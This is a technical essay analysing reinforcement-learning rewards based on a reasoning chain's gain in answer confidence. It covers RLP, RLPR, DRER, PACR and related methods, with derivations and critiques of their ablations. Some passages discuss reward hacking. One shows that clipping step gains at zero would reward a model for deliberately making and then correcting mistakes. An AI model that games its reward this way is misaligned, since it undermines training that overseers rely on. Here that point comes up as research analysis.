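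The word "information" is also misleading for a more basic reason. The gain measures how much a chain helps a limited model use the text it already has. The model writes the chain from that text alone, before it sees the next token. Given the text, the chain and the token are statistically independent, a fact Hatamizadeh and colleagues use in one of their proofs. So the chain cannot contain any information about the token that the text lacks. For example, a list of the primes below 20 adds no facts to the question of what they sum to, but it helps a model that cannot do the whole calculation in one step. The first proposition leads to the same conclusion, because if direct predictions already matched the true distribution q, their cross-entropy would be as low as possible, and no chain could have a positive expected reward.

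### What counts as answering without reasoning

A model's direct-answer score depends on how it is prompted. He and colleagues print both prompts they used for their logic puzzles. In the reasoning prompt, they tell the model to think step by step, ask for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags, and end by opening the reasoning section. In the direct prompt, they leave out the reasoning section and tell the model to answer "by solely using logical reasoning". In both, they tell it to rely strictly on the given premises and offer the same three answers: true, false and unknown.

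He et al. describe the task instructions as identical and conclude that any difference in performance comes from showing or hiding the chain. The central instructions match, but the rest of the wording differs, so the gain combines the effect of the chain with the effect of the prompt. If a differently worded direct prompt gave the reference answer a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.20, every log gain would fall by 0.405 nats. Chain C would go from a reward of 0.223 to a penalty of 0.182 with no change to the chain or the model.

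One of He and colleagues' measurements suggests that such effects can be large. They compared the two scores on 500 of their logic puzzles before any training. On puzzles that the model got right both ways, the chain *lowered* the log-probability of the reference answer by an average of 4.76 nats per token. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so the typical reference token must have had a probability below 1% after the chain. Poor reasoning is unlikely to explain this, because the model had just given the right answer. A mismatch in format could explain it, for example if the model wrote its answers in capitals and the reference did not, and the prompts themselves use both "TRUE" and "True". The number could also be a misprint, since He and colleagues describe the changes in this group as marginal gains.

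An alternative is to keep the reasoning prompt but close the reasoning section immediately, so that the wording is the same in both cases. However, a model that has learned always to fill the section may have rarely encountered an empty one, and its confidence could drop because the text is unfamiliar rather than because it needs to reason. The gain would then be too high for every chain. Yu and colleagues define their direct score as that of decoding the reference answer without intermediate reasoning, which fits either design.

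RLP prompts the model to think briefly and then continue the text in the same style, without jumping to a final boxed answer. This instruction could make some next tokens more likely even without the chain. If the copy scores the text without the instruction, the chain's reward also includes any increase due to the instruction.

A fairer comparison might replace the chain with an irrelevant one of the same length and change nothing else. The gain over this control would exclude the effects of the prompt and format. But it would no longer be a gain over answering directly, and an irrelevant chain might distract the model and make the real chain look better than it is.

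### Which copy of the model answers directly

DRER scores both texts with the current model, so the two scores come from the same parameters and any difference between them comes from the text. RLP uses the slowly updated copy instead. Its reward therefore has two parts:

r(z) = [log P_θ(w | s, z) − log P_θ(w | s)] + [log P_θ(w | s) − log P_φ(w | s)].

The first bracket is the effect of the chain on the current model. The second is the improvement in direct answering since the copy's parameters were current, which doesn't depend on the chain. Suppose training has raised the current model's direct probability to 0.30 while the copy's remains at 0.20. Chain C, which gives the answer a probability of 0.25, still earns 0.223 nats, although it makes the current model less confident than answering directly does.

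Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue against both simpler choices. They say the improving model would move too far from a frozen copy, and that a badly outdated copy makes gains artificially easy. Gains become easier because the second bracket keeps growing if direct answering improves while the copy stays fixed. They also argue that using the current model would make the difference collapse toward zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

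That second argument is less convincing. The two scores come from different texts, so they can differ even when the parameters are the same, as 0.80 and 0.20 do in the example. They would converge only if the chain stopped making a difference, and then a reward near zero would be correct. DRER compares the current model with itself, and its reward rose sharply during training, according to He and colleagues.

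A related worry is that a model could raise its reward by becoming worse at answering directly. Hatamizadeh and colleagues reply that the copy is an average of the model's past versions, so it can get worse only if the model does first, which would immediately lower the reward. This assumes that a model that gets worse without a chain also gets worse with one, which isn't necessarily true. A better protection is that their method treats the reward as a fixed number when computing the update, so no part of the update is aimed at lowering the direct-answer score. That score could still fall as a side effect of training on chains.

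How far the copy lags depends on the length of training as well as the update rule. With a decay of 0.999 per step, the starting parameters still make up 82% of the average after 200 steps and 37% after 1,000. Several of RLP's experiments ran for 200 steps, so their copy was closer to a frozen model than to a moving one.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested four rates, from 0.99 to 0.9995, and found the best average accuracy at 0.999. The four results range only from 38.8% to 39.5%, so the differences could be due to chance. This is more plausible because RLP computes advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward, which cancels any score that all the group's chains share. Hatamizadeh and colleagues did not test the two alternatives they argue against, a frozen copy and the current model.

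## When the direct-answer score changes what is learned

In group-relative training, all the chains in a group answer the same question, so they share one direct-answer score. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes anything the chains share. In RLP, this cancels the direct-answer score exactly, so the score never affects what the model learns. The score affects learning in RLPR and DRER only because these methods clip or squash the gain.

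### The cancellation in RLP

For each text, the model writes G chains, z₁ to z_G, and the program computes the direct-answer score once. Write Sᵢ for the log-probability of the true next token after chain zᵢ, and b for its log-probability under the copy that does no reasoning:

Sᵢ = log P_θ(w | s, zᵢ), b = log P_φ(w | s), rᵢ = Sᵢ − b.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues define the advantage of chain i as

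Aᵢ = G/(G − 1) × (rᵢ − r̄),

where r̄ is the group's mean reward. Since b is the same for every chain,

r̄ = (1/G) Σⱼ (Sⱼ − b) = S̄ − b,
rᵢ − r̄ = (Sᵢ − b) − (S̄ − b) = Sᵢ − S̄,
Aᵢ = G/(G − 1) × (Sᵢ − S̄).

The last line does not contain b and is the advantage that RLOO would assign if the reward were the log-probability of the next token after the chain alone. The rest of the update does not contain b either. The program multiplies the advantage by the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, limits how far that ratio can move, and averages over the tokens of the chain.

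The copy's parameters follow the model's, but they could influence the model only through b. Two runs with the same starting model and random draws would therefore end with the same model, apart from rounding errors, whether b came from a lagged copy, a frozen copy or the current model, or the program set it to zero. If b were set to zero, the developer would not need to keep a second copy of the model in memory.

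This result is derived from the published formulas, not from experiments, and it applies only if the training code follows them. That was hard to check at first, because the linked code repository held only a licence and a PDF, according to a reader who replied when Hatamizadeh and colleagues presented the method in October 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers.

The closest the paper comes to a test is its comparison of four update rates for the copy. It reports a bell-shaped curve with a clear peak, whereas the derivation implies a flat line, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Setting b to zero and repeating each run a few times would be a much better test.

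If the derivation is right, experiments with plain log-probability rewards are also evidence about RLP's gain reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran such experiments, using RLOO advantages and no direct-answer score. Their method doesn't match RLP exactly, because their update also trains the model to give the reference answer after the chain, while RLP's update changes only the probabilities of the chain's tokens.

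### The case for a lagged copy

Hatamizadeh and colleagues give the copy a much larger role. They write that it is "intentionally lagged to mitigate reward hacking", and that any spurious improvement in the reward disappears as the copy catches up. On their project page, they add that comparing with the moving copy "ensures meaningful credit assignment".

These statements may be true of the reward but not of the update. When the copy's direct-answer score rises, the reward falls by the same amount for every chain in the group, so the advantages stay the same.

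Hatamizadeh and colleagues give an example of four chains with rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, all of which make the next token less likely than direct answering does. The advantages are −0.33, −0.07, 0.07 and 0.33, so training reinforces the last chain even though it does harm. They reasonably defend this by saying that the update acts on the relative usefulness of the chains, and that favouring the least harmful one still raises the average reward. But if the direct-answer score were one nat lower, the rewards would be 0.20, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70, and the advantages would not change. The model would get the same update even though every chain would now be helpful.

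RLP still has some protection against reward hacking, because confidence in a wrong token lowers the reward. A plain log-probability reward has the same protection, so the protection doesn't come from the copy.

Averaged over many texts, the gain over the direct-answer score also estimates how much the model's reasoning helps, and a developer could use it to decide whether the model should reason at all. The update could teach the model whether to reason only if direct answering were one of the responses in the group. Direct answering would then compete with the chains and become more likely if most of them did worse. RLP rules this out by requiring every chain to contain at least one token.

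### Training without groups

Some algorithms do not compare several responses to one question. REINFORCE, the simplest, can sample a single response and multiply its reward by the gradient ∇ log P(z | x), the direction in parameter space that makes the chain more probable. Subtracting b from the reward then changes each individual update, but not the average one:

E_z[b ∇ log P(z | x)] = b Σ_z P(z | x) ∇ log P(z | x)
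= b Σ_z ∇P(z | x)
= b ∇ Σ_z P(z | x) = b ∇1 = 0.

The second line follows because the gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. The third follows because the probabilities of all possible chains add up to 1 for any parameters. The result holds for any b that does not depend on the sampled chain, such as the direct-answer score.

It also requires the program to treat b as a constant. If b came from the current model and the program differentiated through it, the update would contain the extra term −∇ log P_θ(w | s), which does not average to zero. This term would train the model to be worse at answering directly. RLP and RLPR both avoid it by treating the whole reward as a constant.

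Subtracting b does change the noise. If the gradients for different chains are about equally large, the noise grows with the mean square of the rewards. In the earlier example, the reference answer has a probability of 0.80 after chain A, 0.10 after chain B and 0.25 after chain C. With plain log-probabilities as rewards, the mean square is 2.42. Subtracting the direct-answer score, log 0.20, reduces it to 0.82, close to the 0.72 that subtracting the chains' mean reward would give.

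The subtraction can also increase noise. If the direct probability were 0.0001, the mean square would rise to 63, far worse than with no subtraction. Subtracting the direct-answer score helps when it is close to the typical score after a chain, and hurts when reasoning makes an enormous difference, which is when chains are most useful.

The version of REINFORCE in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* is a middle case. It subtracts the average reward of a whole batch. If the batch contains different questions, a plain log-probability reward gives nearly every chain on an easy question a positive advantage and nearly every chain on a hard one a negative advantage. These effects average out over many samples, but they add a lot of noise. Subtracting each question's direct-answer score can remove much of it. Some implementations also divide by the standard deviation of the batch, in which case the direct-answer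 scores also scale every update in the batch by the same factor.

The "debiasing" that Yu and colleagues aim for is therefore a good reason to subtract the direct-answer score in an algorithm that compares different questions. GRPO already removes this bias by subtracting the group mean.

### Clipping and squashing

The cancellation still holds after dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, because shifting every reward by the same amount does not change their spread. It also holds when the log gain is added to a reward for correctness, because b is still the same for every response.

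With clipping or tanh, the direct-answer score no longer cancels out, because it affects how far apart the rewards of two given chains are. The table shows each chain's reward minus the group mean when the direct probability is 0.20 and when it is 0.70, with the chains and their own probabilities unchanged.

| Reward | Direct probability | Chain A | Chain B | Chain C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log gain | 0.20 | 1.08 | −1.00 | −0.08 |
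| Log gain | 0.70 | 1.08 | −1.00 | −0.08 |
| tanh of the log gain | 0.20 | 0.72 | −0.77 | 0.05 |
| tanh of the log gain | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.43 | −0.24 |
| Clipped difference | 0.20 | 0.38 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Clipped difference | 0.70 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Chain C gives the answer a probability of 0.25, which is slightly above a direct-answer probability of 0.20 but far below one of 0.70. Under tanh, raising the direct-answer probability from 0.20 to 0.70 therefore changes the sign of C's value. It also shrinks chain B's penalty, because tanh is almost flat for large losses and gives B and C similar rewards, −0.96 and −0.77. With clipping, B and C both receive zero at 0.70, although the answer is two and a half times as probable after C as after B.

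For RLPR the effect has a simple form. With m(z) for the mean token probability after the chain and m₀ for the direct one, as before,

clip(m(z) − m₀, 0, 1) = max(m(z), m₀) − m₀.

The final m₀ cancels within a group, which leaves max(m(z), m₀). So in group-relative training, RLPR's reward is equivalent to the mean probability, except that any chain scoring below direct answering is treated as if it had scored m₀.

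Clipping rewards at zero also affects which questions RLPR trains on, because RLPR filters out groups whose rewards vary too little. If every chain in a group does worse than direct answering, clipping sets all of their rewards to zero, and the filter removes the group. Subtraction alone would not affect the filter, because it lowers every reward in a group by the same amount. Any other rule that selects questions by their direct-answer score, such as leaving out those the model can already answer without reasoning, would also change what the model learns.

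RLPR's rewards are small on questions that the model answers well directly, but the updates may not be, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With a direct probability of 0.70, the three clipped rewards are 0.10, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. With a direct probability of 0.20, the advantages are similar: 1.41, −0.80 and −0.61. The filter may drop some groups with small rewards, but those that remain have as much weight as any other group.

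The effect of tanh depends on the size of the gains. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line (a gain of 0.1 nats becomes 0.0997), so the direct-answer score still nearly cancels. DRER's gains are usually much larger. On the logic puzzles that He and colleagues used, chains that turned a wrong answer into a right one raised the log-probability by an average of 1.81 nats per token before training, and chains that did the reverse lowered it by 3.79. The tanh of these values is 0.95 and −0.999. At such sizes, DRER's gain term is close to a yes-or-no signal of whether the chain beat direct answering, which RLP's update doesn't contain.

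### RLPR's debiasing ablation

Yu and colleagues tested the debiasing step by training a model without it. Accuracy fell from 55.4% to 52.7% on TheoremQA and from 56.5% to 54.1% on Minerva, and they concluded that debiasing is effective.

The comparison does not isolate the subtraction, because the model without debiasing trained on the plain mean probability and so lost the clipping as well. If the advantages come from a group mean, subtraction alone has no effect, and any real difference must come from the clipping, either directly or through its effect on the filter. The benefit would then come from giving the same reward to all chains that are worse than direct answering and from skipping questions on which no chain helps, and would have little to do with removing bias. Training a third model with the subtraction but without the clipping would separate the two effects.

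The difference is also fairly small. Yu and colleagues used 747 TheoremQA questions, so 2.7 percentage points correspond to about 20 of them, averaged over two attempts at each. Removing the filter instead had a similar effect, with losses of 2.9 and 1.4 points. Both benchmark scores moved in the same direction, but they came from the same pair of trained models, so they are weaker evidence than results from two separate training runs would be. The ablation gives some reason to keep RLPR's reward as it is, but little reason to think that a direct-answer score would help a method that does not clip.

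### How DRER's gain ranks responses

DRER adds its gain term, which lies between −1 and 1, to a larger reward for correctness and format.

| Response | Task reward | Range with the gain term |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Wrong answer, right format | −0.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | −2.5 | −3.5 to −1.5 |

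He and colleagues give the gain term a weight of 1. Among well-formatted responses, a wrong answer could receive a higher reward than a right one only if that weight were above 1.75. But a well-formatted wrong answer can receive a higher reward than a right answer that is in the wrong format but still readable by the program. With a very harmful chain, such a right answer receives little more than 0, while a well-formatted wrong answer with a helpful chain can receive up to 0.5.

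The ranking is only part of the story, because the sign of the advantage decides whether a chain becomes more or less probable. Suppose all responses have the right format and a share p of them are right. The average task reward is then 3p − 0.5(1 − p). A right answer falls below the group's average reward if its gain term is lower than the group's average gain term by more than

3.5 × (1 − p).

If half the answers are right, a chain that leads to a right answer becomes less probable only if its shortfall exceeds 1.75, which is close to the maximum possible. A right answer after a useless or harmful chain will therefore almost always be reinforced, though less strongly than one after a helpful chain. If fifteen of sixteen answers are right, a shortfall of 0.22 is enough to make the chain less probable. If all sixteen are right, any chain with a below-average gain becomes less probable.

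The gain term thus has the most influence on groups from which the model would learn little or nothing through outcome-only training. It can discourage chains that don't contribute to the answer when the model always gets a question right. On questions that the model always gets wrong, it can favour the chains that gave the reference answer the highest probability.

In their main experiment, He and colleagues added DRER to DAPO, which filters out groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. In the mixed groups that remain, the gain term mostly adjusts the strength of updates whose direction is already set by correctness. They also added DRER to plain GRPO, which keeps the uniform groups, so the gain term has more influence on training in that experiment. Filtering by the variation in total reward, as RLPR does, could also keep many uniform groups.

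Under GRPO, however, keeping them enlarges even trivial differences in the gain terms, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reflects only those terms once correctness no longer varies. Suppose all sixteen answers are right, and for a one-token answer eight chains make the reference ten times as likely while the other eight make it fourteen times as likely. Their gain terms are 0.98 and 0.99, but their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as outcome-only training gives to wrong and right answers in an evenly divided group.

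## Rewarding single steps rather than whole chains

Researchers call a reward dense either because it can take many values instead of only 0 and 1, or because it gives each part of a chain its own value. Only the second kind addresses the criticism that GRPO and RLOO credit every token in a response equally.

DRER's reward is dense only in that its gain term is graded. Training copies one advantage to every token of a response. RLP could give each position in a text its own reward, but its experiments scored one position per document, and all the tokens of a chain shared one advantage.

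### How step gains add up

To score steps separately, a program splits the chain into K steps and measures the model's confidence after each. Let S_k be the log-probability of the reference answer after the first k steps, and S₀ the direct-answer score. The gain from step k is

g_k = S_k − S_k₋₁.

*PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) starts a new step at every line break or full stop and merges fragments of fewer than five tokens with the previous step. It measures S_k by cutting the chain off after step k, appending a phrase such as "So the final answer is", and scoring the reference answer. The direct-answer score uses the same phrase after an empty chain, so a difference in wording cannot inflate the gain.

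Added together, the step gains equal the whole-chain gain:

g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (S_K − S_K₋₁) = S_K − S₀.

When the step gains are summed, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. A program that gives every token this total is therefore using the whole-chain gain, but computing it with K + 1 forward passes instead of two. If each pass reprocesses the chain from the start, a chain of twenty equal steps requires processing 10.5 times its length. Storing the model's internal results for the earlier text avoids most of this, because each pass then processes only the answer.

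Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with all the rewards from that step on, because a step can help or harm later ones. If each step's reward is its gain in confidence, the credit for step k adds up to S_K − S_k₋₁. The second term depends only on the text before step k, so subtracting it, like subtracting the direct-answer score, leaves the average update the same as if every step received the final confidence S_K. Using step gains can still make the updates less noisy, by removing the effect of earlier steps from the credit for later ones. To change the average update, a method has to discount later gains, clip or rescale them, or credit each step with its own gain alone.

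### The link to reward shaping

Adding extra rewards to guide a model toward a rare success is called reward shaping. The danger is that the model will pursue the extra rewards instead of the success. Potential-based shaping avoids this with a function Φ, the potential, that rates every state. For a move from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that rewards of this form leave the best policy (way of acting) unchanged. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) gives the theorem in its full strength: no other form guarantees this. The potential does not have to be accurate and may even change during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). In tasks of limited length, however, it has to be zero in every final state.

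With γ = 1 and the model's confidence as the potential, F is exactly the step gain. The condition on final states is the problem. If the potential drops to zero once the model has answered, the last move earns −S_K, and the total becomes

(S_K − S₀) − S_K = −S₀.

This is the same for every chain. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that shaping then shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

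A method that rewards step gains without this last term keeps the final confidence in the total, so the guarantee does not apply. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) arrives at such a total under GRPO. It uses a score for the quality of the reasoning as its potential, and the shaping terms of a complete response add up to the score of its final state. Keeping the final confidence can change which behaviour is best. In an earlier example, a pair of chains with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 gives more right answers on average than a pair with 0.3 each. If the final log-probability is added to the correctness reward with a weight above about 0.07, the second pair gets the higher average reward.

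Meeting the condition would remove the benefit for any method that gives each response a single advantage, because the shaping terms would add up to −S₀, which is the same for every response in the group and so cancels. With separate credit for each step, the shaping terms from step k on add up to −S_k₋₁. This sum serves as a baseline for the outcome reward and reduces noise if confidence so far predicts success well.

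### Whether to punish a detour

Suppose the model answers the question about primes below 20 in four steps, one of which is a mistake that the next step corrects. The table shows the credit, in nats, that each step gets under four methods.

| Step | Probability of 77 | Own gain | Own gain, clipped at zero | Gain over previous high | All gains from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct answer) | 0.20 | | | | |
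| 1. Lists the eight primes | 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 2. Adds 9 to the list | 0.10 | −1.386 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 3. Notices that 9 = 3 × 3 and removes it | 0.50 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 0.223 | 2.079 |
| 4. Adds up the list | 0.80 | 0.470 | 0.470 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Total | | 1.386 | 2.773 | 1.386 | |

If the reward for each step is only that step's own gain in confidence, step 2 receives a heavy penalty even if the model later corrects the mistake. This discourages errors, but it also discourages useful steps that temporarily lower confidence, such as trying an idea that turns out to be wrong.

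Clipping step rewards at zero removes the penalty but creates a worse problem, because the model can increase its reward by making mistakes and then correcting them. The chain now earns 2.773 nats, twice as much as one in which confidence rises directly from 0.20 to 0.80. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) clips in this way for agents that act over many turns, to avoid penalising temporary drops in confidence. Its reward also includes an efficiency term, which may reduce the incentive for deliberate detours.

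Crediting each step with all later gains seems fairest. Step 2 gets positive credit here because the model later corrected the mistake. If the model usually fails to correct such mistakes, most chains with a step like this end with low confidence, so the average credit for the step is low, in line with the harm it typically does. The credit is noisy, though, because it depends on everything the model happens to write after the step.

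All four columns also share a weakness, because S_k measures how well the model would do if it answered immediately, not if it kept reasoning. A step that chooses the right method may barely raise it. *Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two on 225 unfinished chains for 84 GSM8K problems, completing each chain 32 times. The rank correlation between immediate confidence and the share of correct completions was 0.62. Confidence is thus a useful but rough guide on problems with two or three steps, and could be a worse one where the answer only emerges at the end.

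### Rewarding a steady rise

Yoon and colleagues' method, PACR (Progressively Ascending Confidence Reward), has two versions, both of which add a confidence term to the reward for a correct answer.

Sparse-PACR rewards a chain for the share of its steps that raise confidence, so the four-step chain above would score 0.75. The size of each rise makes no difference, so a chain with many tiny rises can score higher than one with a single large rise among routine steps. Sparse-PACR rewards this share because chains with right answers had a larger share of steps that raised confidence than chains with wrong answers. Among the chains with right answers, those that GPT-5 judged coherent also had a larger share than those it judged spurious.

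Dense-PACR credits each step separately. For each step, it adds up the gains from that step on, discounting later ones, and rescales the sums for same-numbered steps across the group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a chain has no step with that number, its sum counts as zero. Once all the other chains have ended, any positive sum in the longest chain therefore becomes 1, however small it is, which may encourage extra steps.

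Yoon and colleagues compared both versions with Dr. GRPO, an outcome-only method that drops GRPO's divisions by standard deviation and response length. They trained on the MATH dataset with eight responses per question and tested on five mathematical benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent, and its last column shows Dense-PACR's gain over Dr. GRPO on the benchmarks other than AIME 2024.

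| Starting model | Dr. GRPO | Sparse-PACR | Dense-PACR | Dense gain without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.7 | 42.6 | 44.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 51.0 | 52.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.6 | 55.3 | 57.6 | +2.1 |

For the two Qwen2.5 models, most of the improvement comes from AIME 2024, where the 7B model's rise from 30.0% to 43.3% represents four more correct answers out of 30. Yoon and colleagues describe their results as averages over three runs, but all nine trained models have AIME scores equal to a whole number of correct answers, which would be very unlikely for such averages. The result for Qwen3-4B is stronger because it includes a gain of 8.2 points on OlympiadBench, which is much larger than AIME.

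In an experiment relevant to detours, Yoon and colleagues replaced the scaling from 0 to 1 with a leave-one-out comparison, which gives steps with below-average sums a negative advantage. The model learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower accuracy. They conclude that punishing weak steps cuts exploration short. But the two versions also differ in scale. The leave-one-out version keeps the sums in nats, and a single step can gain several nats (one that introduced a key formula gained 4.83), so the confidence term may have outweighed the reward for correctness. Dividing the leave-one-out values by the group's range would separate the two explanations.

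Yoon and colleagues also prove that steps written by a model that already knows the answer never lower confidence on average. The average gain equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative, between the steps the model would write knowing the answer and those it would write without it. The proof uses Bayes' rule, so it requires the confidence before a step to equal the average confidence after it. Confidence measured by forcing an immediate answer may not meet this condition. The result also doesn't show that steps that raise confidence are sound, since a model that knows the answer may work backwards from it.

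### Paying only for new highs

Marginal Information Gain, the method of *Discovering Process–Outcome Credit*, avoids paying twice for the same progress. It keeps a running record of the highest confidence so far, called the watermark, and pays a step only for exceeding it. With ℓ_k for the log-probability per token of the reference answer after step k,

h₀ = ℓ₀, h_k = max(h_k₋₁, ℓ_k), g_k = max(0, ℓ_k − h_k₋₁).

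In the four-step chain, the correction in step 3 earns only 0.223 nats because the reward counts only the rise from the previous high of 0.40 to 0.50, so making a mistake and then undoing it earns nothing.

The paper presents this as credit for individual steps, but its training algorithm adds the step rewards together, normalises the totals within the group and gives every token of the reasoning the same advantage. Since each g_k equals h_k − h_k₋₁, the total is

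g₁ + … + g_K = h_K − h₀ = max(ℓ₀, ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K) − ℓ₀.

The method rewards the highest confidence reached at any point in the chain, with the direct-answer score as a floor. If step 3 raises confidence sharply and step 4 adds nothing, training reinforces both steps equally. A chain that reaches a probability of 0.80 and then falls to 0.10 earns the same confidence reward as one that stays at 0.80, and only the separate reward for correctness distinguishes them.

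The same paper compares several ways of turning step scores into one number, according to how well each predicts the share of right completions.

| Score for the chain | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Final confidence | 0.827 |
| New highs, added up | 0.671 |
| Final confidence minus direct-answer score | 0.670 |
| Step gains, with each loss capped at 0.1 | 0.411 |

Rewarding only new highs in confidence predicts success no better than the plain whole-chain gain. Final confidence alone predicts it much better, presumably because right answers to easy questions come with high confidence but little gain. That advantage would mostly disappear within a group, where all chains share one direct-answer score. The last row supports the worry about clipping, since the score predicts success much less well when it rewards recoveries in full but penalizes mistakes only lightly.

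The method trains the model with this reward and an outcome and format reward, and also has it imitate its own correct, well-formatted responses. The experiments used two 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one for text and one for images, with four responses per question. On the question set SCQ5K-EN, the method raised accuracy from 64.0% to 73.0%, while plain GRPO lowered it to 62.0%. GRPO had higher first-attempt accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of errors about images.

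The imitation term makes it hard to tell how much the step reward contributed. Removing that term lowered accuracy only from 61.4% to 60.8% on MATH, but from 13.3% to zero on AIME 2025, a difference of four questions. The version without imitation is fairer to compare with GRPO. It scored 79.1% on the easiest MATH problems and 35.1% on the hardest, while GRPO scored 74.4% and 33.6%. These percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 43 and 134, so each difference is two problems.

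Scoring also takes more compute than in PACR. To allow for equivalent answers, the program scores up to five extra wordings of each MATH answer after every step and keeps the highest score. A ten-step chain can require more than fifty scores.

### Learning to Think

In *Learning to Think*, Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) aim to make reasoning both shorter and more accurate. They first cut chains off at up to 30 points and asked the model to answer. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy peaked after about 16 to 20 segments and then declined. Stopping at 16 did about as well as continuing to 24.

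Their method, L2T, divides a chain into segments called episodes and gives episode k the reward

r_k = J_k − J_k₋₁ − β × (increase in information stored in the parameters),

where J_k is the probability of a correct answer after the episode. Wang and colleagues derive the first part from the information that the model's parameters hold about the right answer. That quantity is too expensive to compute, so they substitute the rise in the probability of being correct, which takes two forward passes per episode. In practice, then, this part is an ordinary step gain, measured in probability.

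The penalty is more unusual. Wang and colleagues approximate it as

dᵀ(g gᵀ)d = (g · d)²,

where d is the change in a compressed version of the parameters and g is the gradient of the log-probability of the episode's text. To first order, g · d is how much the parameter change alters that log-probability. The penalty therefore charges for large shifts in how likely the model is to write the episode, not for the number of tokens. Long episodes may still pay more, because more of their tokens can shift. It is also unclear which parameter change d refers to, since the published pseudo-code updates the model only after processing all the episodes.

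The objective adds up the rewards of all episodes, so the intermediate probabilities cancel, leaving the final probability of a correct answer minus the initial one. The final probability has the same average as a 0-or-1 reward for correctness, so the gain terms in effect give the outcome reward more weight. Only the penalty changes what the model is trained to maximise.

Wang and colleagues trained three models that could already reason at length and tested them on AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and Minerva. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

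| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | L2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5 | 55.0 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.3 | 63.3 | 65.1 |

L2T beat GRPO on every benchmark for all three models, using about half as many tokens. A simple length penalty lowered average accuracy by about three points or more. Removing L2T's own penalty increased token use by about 12% and lowered accuracy somewhat, so the penalty accounts for only a small part of the reduction in tokens. Replacing the gain with a trained reward model's score lowered accuracy by 1.9%. Wang and colleagues did not test the whole-chain gain with the same penalty, a comparison that would show whether dividing the chain into episodes helps.

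### Turns of search agents

A search agent answers a question over several turns, each with a query and a result, so its work divides naturally into steps. The word "information" also fits a search result better than a chain of thought, because the result can contain facts the model lacked.

*Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, or IGPO, is meant to provide a learning signal even when every attempt fails. It rewards each turn before the last for how much it raises the model's probability of the reference answer, and rewards the final turn for the answer itself. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), a later method that uses the same reward, computing it takes one additional forward pass over the answer per turn. This is little computation compared with running a search and generating the next query.

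*CIGPO* (2026) measures the gain with a frozen copy of the model, so the reward for a turn depends only on the evidence the agent has collected, not on whether training has made the model memorise the answer. The method places each gain at the end of its turn and does not pass discounted rewards back to earlier turns, which could undervalue preparatory searches. If the question asks where a film's director was born, finding the director's name may barely raise confidence in the birthplace, although the next search depends on it.

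*TIPS* (Xie et al.) scores turns with a separate teacher model and uses potential-based shaping to keep the best policy unchanged. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on seven question-answering benchmarks, its average exact-match score was 11.8% higher than PPO's, and its F1 score, which gives credit for partly matching answers, was 13.6% higher. TIPS also beat GRPO.

*InfoPO* is meant for agents that have to ask users what they want. It credits a turn when the user's feedback changes what the agent does next. That change can be for the worse, so this reward measures progress less reliably than a gain in confidence in a known answer does.

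### Stages and random cut-offs

Two other methods use step gains to select training examples. One of them, *CoME* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), trains an agent that operates phone apps in four stages: it summarises the screen, plans a subtask, decides on an action and writes the command. Separate reward models estimate the log-probability of the correct command after each of the first three stages. For each action, the program samples several chains and pairs a rejected chain with a preferred one, in which every stage raised that probability and the action was right. The agent then learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred chain more likely relative to the rejected one.

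Requiring confidence to rise at every stage, rather than only overall, rules out detours. The agent chose the right action 67.0% of the time on the AITZ benchmark and 72.6% on AMEX, compared with 65.4% and 70.2% when the pairs depended only on the action. Most of the AITZ improvement was in choosing where to tap, while typing and button presses became slightly less accurate. Using reward models with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion did not help.

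*REChart* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applies a running best score to chart editing. While example chains are being generated, a program draws and scores the chart after each episode. If three episodes in a row fail to beat the best score so far, the program deletes them and adds a criticism of the current approach. During later reinforcement learning, the program cuts each chain off at a random point and credits only the last segment before the cut. This avoids scoring every step, while still allowing every part of the reasoning to receive credit over many chains. The finished model used 79% fewer reasoning tokens than the original and scored 13.3 points higher on average, although these figures include the effect of training on 200,000 example chains.

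## What a high gain does and does not show about the reasoning

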